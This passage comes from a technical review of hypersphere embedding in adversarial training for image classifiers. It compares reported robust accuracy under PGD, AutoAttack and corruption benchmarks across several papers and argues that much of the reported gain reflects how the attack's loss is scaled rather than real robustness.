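|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the correct class | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with the closest wrong class | −0.006 | 0.40 |
| Cosine with each of the other eight | −0.006 | −0.09 |
| Label | correct | wrong |
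| Cross-entropy without a scale | 2.25 | 2.02 |
| Cross-entropy at s = 15 | 1.59 | 1.71 |

An attack that maximizes the unscaled loss selects the first version, which the network still labels correctly. At a scale of 15, it selects the second. Ranking the two versions by the difference between the correct logit and the largest wrong one would give the correct order at any scale.

Pang and colleagues used that difference in two attacks that estimate gradients by querying the network, and the gains from hypersphere embedding were small. After 80 iterations of one of these attacks, SPSA, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy from 65.67% to 65.97% for PGD-AT and from 65.32% to 65.62% for TRADES, but lowered it from 65.14% to 63.89% for ALP. These attacks are much weaker than PGD with full knowledge of the network, so the results are weak evidence of the true robust accuracy. They are consistent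 with the explanation that much of the larger gain depends on the scale of the attack's loss.

Croce and Hein had found the opposite problem, in which logits were so large that PGD failed. A network can therefore look more robust than it is if its logits are either too large or too small. The reviewer who called the gains marginal had also warned Pang and colleagues that manipulating the logits could create "a false sense of improvements" under PGD. The reviewer attributed this risk to weaker gradients, whereas the calculation above suggests that the gradients point toward too many classes at once.

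### Normalizing features, class vectors or both

The ablation, which tests the components separately, points the same way. All of these networks use PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

| Normalization | Unchanged images | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| Class vectors only | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| Features only | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| Both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| Both, with a margin of 0.2 | 86.19% | 59.36% |

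Neither normalization adds much alone, but together they add five points. The derivation for the attack doesn't predict this. In that derivation, feature normalization removes the wasted part of each step, but feature normalization alone adds only half a point.

The size of the logits offers a simpler explanation. Normalizing only the features or only the class vectors to length one leaves the other free to grow and make the logits large. Normalizing both confines every logit to the range from −1 to 1, and accuracy under PGD-20 jumps when this happens. The two normalizations may also help each other during training, but an ablation that uses only PGD-20 can't distinguish that benefit from a weakening of the attack. Repeating the ablation with the scaled loss would separate the two effects.

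The same doubt applies to the choice of scale and margin. Pang and colleagues varied both with TRADES:

| Margin m | Scale s | PGD-20 | Unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 50.33% | 89.34% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 58.75% | 85.70% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 60.17% | 85.30% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 62.02% | 84.88% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 57.51% | 77.67% |
| 0 | 15 | 60.35% | 82.53% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 58.05% | 78.05% |

The settings used in the main experiments, a scale of 15 and a margin of 0.2, give the highest accuracy under PGD-20. But a larger training scale lets a network become confident with smaller differences between its cosines. For ten classes, 90% confidence requires a difference of 0.88 at a scale of 5 but only 0.29 at 15. An attack on the unscaled cosines therefore has less information about which wrong class is closest, so some of the rise in accuracy from 58.75% to 62.02% may come from a less effective attack.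 The margin has less influence on the attack. It adds 1.7 points at a scale of 15, but too large a margin lowers accuracy on unchanged images as well.

### ImageNet and corrupted photographs

The largest gains in the 2020 paper are on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues trained four networks on it with FreeAT, which saves time by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

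| Network | Unchanged, FreeAT | Unchanged, with HE | PGD-50, FreeAT | PGD-50, with HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.28% | 61.83% | 31.39% | 39.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.20% | 65.41% | 35.87% | 42.60% |
| WRN-50-2 | 64.18% | 65.28% | 35.38% | 43.47% |
| WRN-101-2 | 66.15% | 66.37% | 38.23% | 45.04% |

The gains of 6.7 to 8.5 points are consistent across networks, but PGD is the only white-box attack reported for them. A missing scale distorts the loss more with 1,000 classes than with ten. With 1,000 classes, a feature exactly on its own class vector gets a probability of 0.27% from unscaled cosines and 96% at the training scale of 10. The reviewer who warned about the logits singled out these gains and the CIFAR-10 results for fast adversarial training (FastAT) as needing stronger attacks. FastAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 46.40% to 52.55% under 50-step PGD.

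Corrupted images test robustness without depending on an attack's loss. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. Hypersphere embedding raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.23% to 77.29% for PGD-AT, from 77.73% to 80.55% for ALP and from 75.36% to 75.78% for TRADES. Only ALP had a large gain, and its accuracy on uncorrupted images rose by almost the same amount.

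On ImageNet-C, mean accuracy for ResNet-50 rose from 28.22% to 30.04%, again close to its gain on unchanged photographs. However, accuracy fell for all three kinds of noise. Averaged over the five strengths, it dropped from 29.2% to 27.0% for Gaussian noise, from 28.0% to 25.8% for shot noise and from 22.3% to 19.9% for impulse noise. Random noise is much less effective than an attack, so this doesn't directly contradict the PGD result. But the network that gained 8.5 points under PGD was not more stable under small pixel changes in general.

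### AutoAttack and a comparable baseline

After the reviews, Pang and colleagues added results under AutoAttack, which includes a PGD attack whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. PGD-AT with hypersphere embedding scored 53.16% with a WRN-34-10 and 53.74% with a WRN-34-20, which has the same depth and twice the width. They called the second result the best so far without additional training data. But they gave no AutoAttack results for PGD-AT alone, or for TRADES with hypersphere embedding, their best method under PGD. One reviewer asked about the missing TRADES result.

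Much of the same team soon provided a suitable baseline in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which compared training choices that papers often treat as details. Weight decay mattered most, and the 21 earlier methods they listed had used three different values among them. With everything else equal, a WRN-34-10 trained with PGD-AT scored 46.43% under AutoAttack at a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% at 0.0002 and 52.19% at 0.0005. Accuracy on unchanged images stayed within 0.3 points.

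The AutoAttack models with hypersphere embedding also used 0.0005, so the table includes only networks trained with that value. Label smoothing moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to the other classes, and softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Training | WRN-34-10, unchanged | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, unchanged | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
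| PGD-AT | 86.07% | 52.19% | 86.97% | 53.26% |
| PGD-AT, label smoothing and softplus | 86.42% | 53.01% | 85.69% | 53.66% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 86.25% | 53.16% | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 85.48% | 53.80% | 86.43% | 54.39% |

Hypersphere embedding adds 0.97 percentage points of robust accuracy for the smaller network and 0.48 for the larger one, equal to 97 and 48 of the 10,000 test images. Label smoothing and softplus add nearly as much without normalizing anything. TRADES without hypersphere embedding does better than both.

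These comparisons are close but not exact, because the networks come from different papers and their training schedules may differ. The baseline's learning rate dropped after 100 and 105 of 110 passes through the data, while the rate in the main 2020 experiments dropped after 75 and 90 of 100. A gain of half a point could come from the schedule.

RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, gives a less favourable result. Pang and colleagues report 57.8% for the WRN-34-10 with hypersphere embedding, while *Bag of Tricks* reports 60.07% for the same architecture with PGD-AT alone. The first figure comes from only 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the apparent loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a five-point gain.

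In the code release for *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) ranked their retrained TRADES networks alongside earlier results without additional data. The WRN-34-20 with hypersphere embedding came third, at 53.74%, behind two TRADES networks. TRADES overtook it with only a higher weight decay (0.0005 instead of 0.0002) and longer training.

### Adding penalties on the angles

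Fakorede and colleagues compared all of these methods on CIFAR-10 under both PGD and AutoAttack, using a WRN-34-10 for each. Their own method, Angular-AT, uses two penalties on angles.

| Training | PGD-500 | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.83% | 51.80% | 0.03 |
| PGD-AT with HE | 57.49% | 51.65% | 5.84 |
| TRADES | 54.84% | 53.06% | 1.78 |
| TRADES with HE | 60.31% | 52.11% | 8.20 |
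| Angular-AT | 63.28% | 52.69% | 10.59 |

For PGD-AT, PGD-500 and AutoAttack give nearly identical results. With hypersphere embedding, PGD-500 misses errors that AutoAttack finds on about 6% of the test images, and with Angular-AT, it misses them on more than 10%. In this comparison, hypersphere embedding doesn't improve on either original method under AutoAttack. Angular-AT improves on PGD-AT by 0.9 points but is slightly below TRADES.

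Some of the figures match the 2020 paper to two decimal places, including all three for TRADES (unchanged images, PGD-20 and PGD-500). Fakorede and colleagues may have copied those values instead of training new networks, so the PGD columns aren't independent confirmation of the 2020 gains. The AutoAttack figures for these methods don't appear in the 2020 paper.

The results for Angular-AT's separate penalties show which angles matter:

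| Loss | PGD-500 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE without a margin | 62.34% | 53.91% | 50.97% |
| With the penalty on the feature's angle | 61.52% | 56.85% | 53.10% |
| With the penalty on close class vectors | 63.37% | 55.06% | 51.15% |
| With both penalties | 63.28% | 56.35% | 52.69% |

The penalty that pulls attacked features towards their class vectors adds 2.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. A second penalty, which spreads out the class vectors, adds 0.2 points by itself, within the variation between four training runs. Adding it to the first penalty lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Fakorede and colleagues kept the second penalty because it compensated for a loss under PGD, but PGD is the attack that most overstates these networks' robustness. With the first penalty alone, their method would have scored 53.10% and just matched TRADES.

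The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18, hypersphere embedding lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 23.89% to 23.55% for PGD-AT and from 24.65% to 24.10% for TRADES. Angular-AT reached 25.32%. On TinyImageNet, the only attacks tested were PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Angular-AT scored 27.27% under PGD and 22.29% under Carlini–Wagner, compared with 22.27% and 20.54% for PGD-AT, so the gain was again much larger under PGD.

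### Positive and negative prototypes

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, try to shape the feature space without letting attacked images move the class vectors. Their method, Adv-DPNP, keeps every class vector, or prototype, on a sphere of radius 40 but lets the length of the features vary. Its loss combines four parts:

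- cross-entropy on both original and attacked images;
- the squared distance from each feature to the prototype of its own class, the positive prototype;
- a term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, the negative prototype;
- a TRADES-like penalty on differences between the predictions for original and attacked images.

In Adv-DPNP, original images update the whole network, but attacked images update only the hidden layers. This prevents attacked images from moving the dog prototype towards the cat prototype, which happens in the oscillation that Pang and colleagues described. Adv-DPNP also keeps the logits large by dividing the product of feature and prototype by the radius, so a feature on its prototype has a logit of 40 for its class. Attacks on the network's output are then not hindered by the flattened probabilities that unscaled cosines produce.

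Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained every method on a ResNet-18 with the settings recommended in *Bag of Tricks*, including its weight decay, so their comparison is the most closely matched. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unchanged | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.78% | 52.75% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
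| PGD-AT with HE | 80.28% | 50.77% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 53.18% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 53.68% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding is less accurate than PGD-AT in every column, including PGD-20. If the evaluation attacked scaled cosines, that would explain why the usual advantage under PGD is missing. The scale and margin were the 2020 values, which were chosen for a much larger network and may not suit a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, however, hypersphere embedding has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the table, 0.75 points above PGD-AT. Fakorede and colleagues found a small drop with the same architecture and dataset, so whether hypersphere embedding helps or hurts seems to depend on the training settings.

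Adv-DPNP's clearest advantage is on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, its AutoAttack accuracy is 1.0 point higher than PGD-AT's and 0.2 points higher than TRADES's. Of the images each model labels correctly before an attack, Adv-DPNP still labels 58.1% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 57.5% for PGD-AT and 60.2% for TRADES. Much of its higher robust accuracy therefore comes from labeling more unchanged images correctly.

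The geometry changes much more than the robustness does. With PGD-AT, the average angle between a CIFAR-10 class vector and its nearest neighbour is 73.9 degrees. Hypersphere embedding widens it to 83.4 degrees and Adv-DPNP to 95.3, close to the maximum of 96.4 for ten classes. For a unit-length feature exactly on its class vector, going from 73.9 to 95.3 degrees increases the distance to the decision boundary from 0.60 to 0.74, or 23%. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP's average angle is 89.9 degrees, within a degree of the maximum, but it gains only 0.4 points over PGD-AT under AutoAttack.

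### Compared with the most robust current networks

The best AutoAttack result for hypersphere embedding on CIFAR-10, 53.74%, was the highest in its category in 2020. It is now close to the RobustBench average of 53.44% that Bunzel reports, and more than 21 points below the top result of 75.28%.

Changes to the angular loss have produced far smaller gains than that, and ordinary choices such as weight decay and network width matter at least as much. In *Bag of Tricks*, Pang and colleagues gained 5.8 points by raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and 1.1 points by doubling the network's width. Hypersphere embedding added about one point to the narrower network and half a point to the wider one.

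Training data and network size account for much of the rest. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured how robustness depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images added to the real ones. Its best network, trained with a balance of the three, reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 experiments with hypersphere embedding and its successors used no additional images and no network larger than a WRN-34-20, so they don't show whether a one-point gain would remain at that scale.
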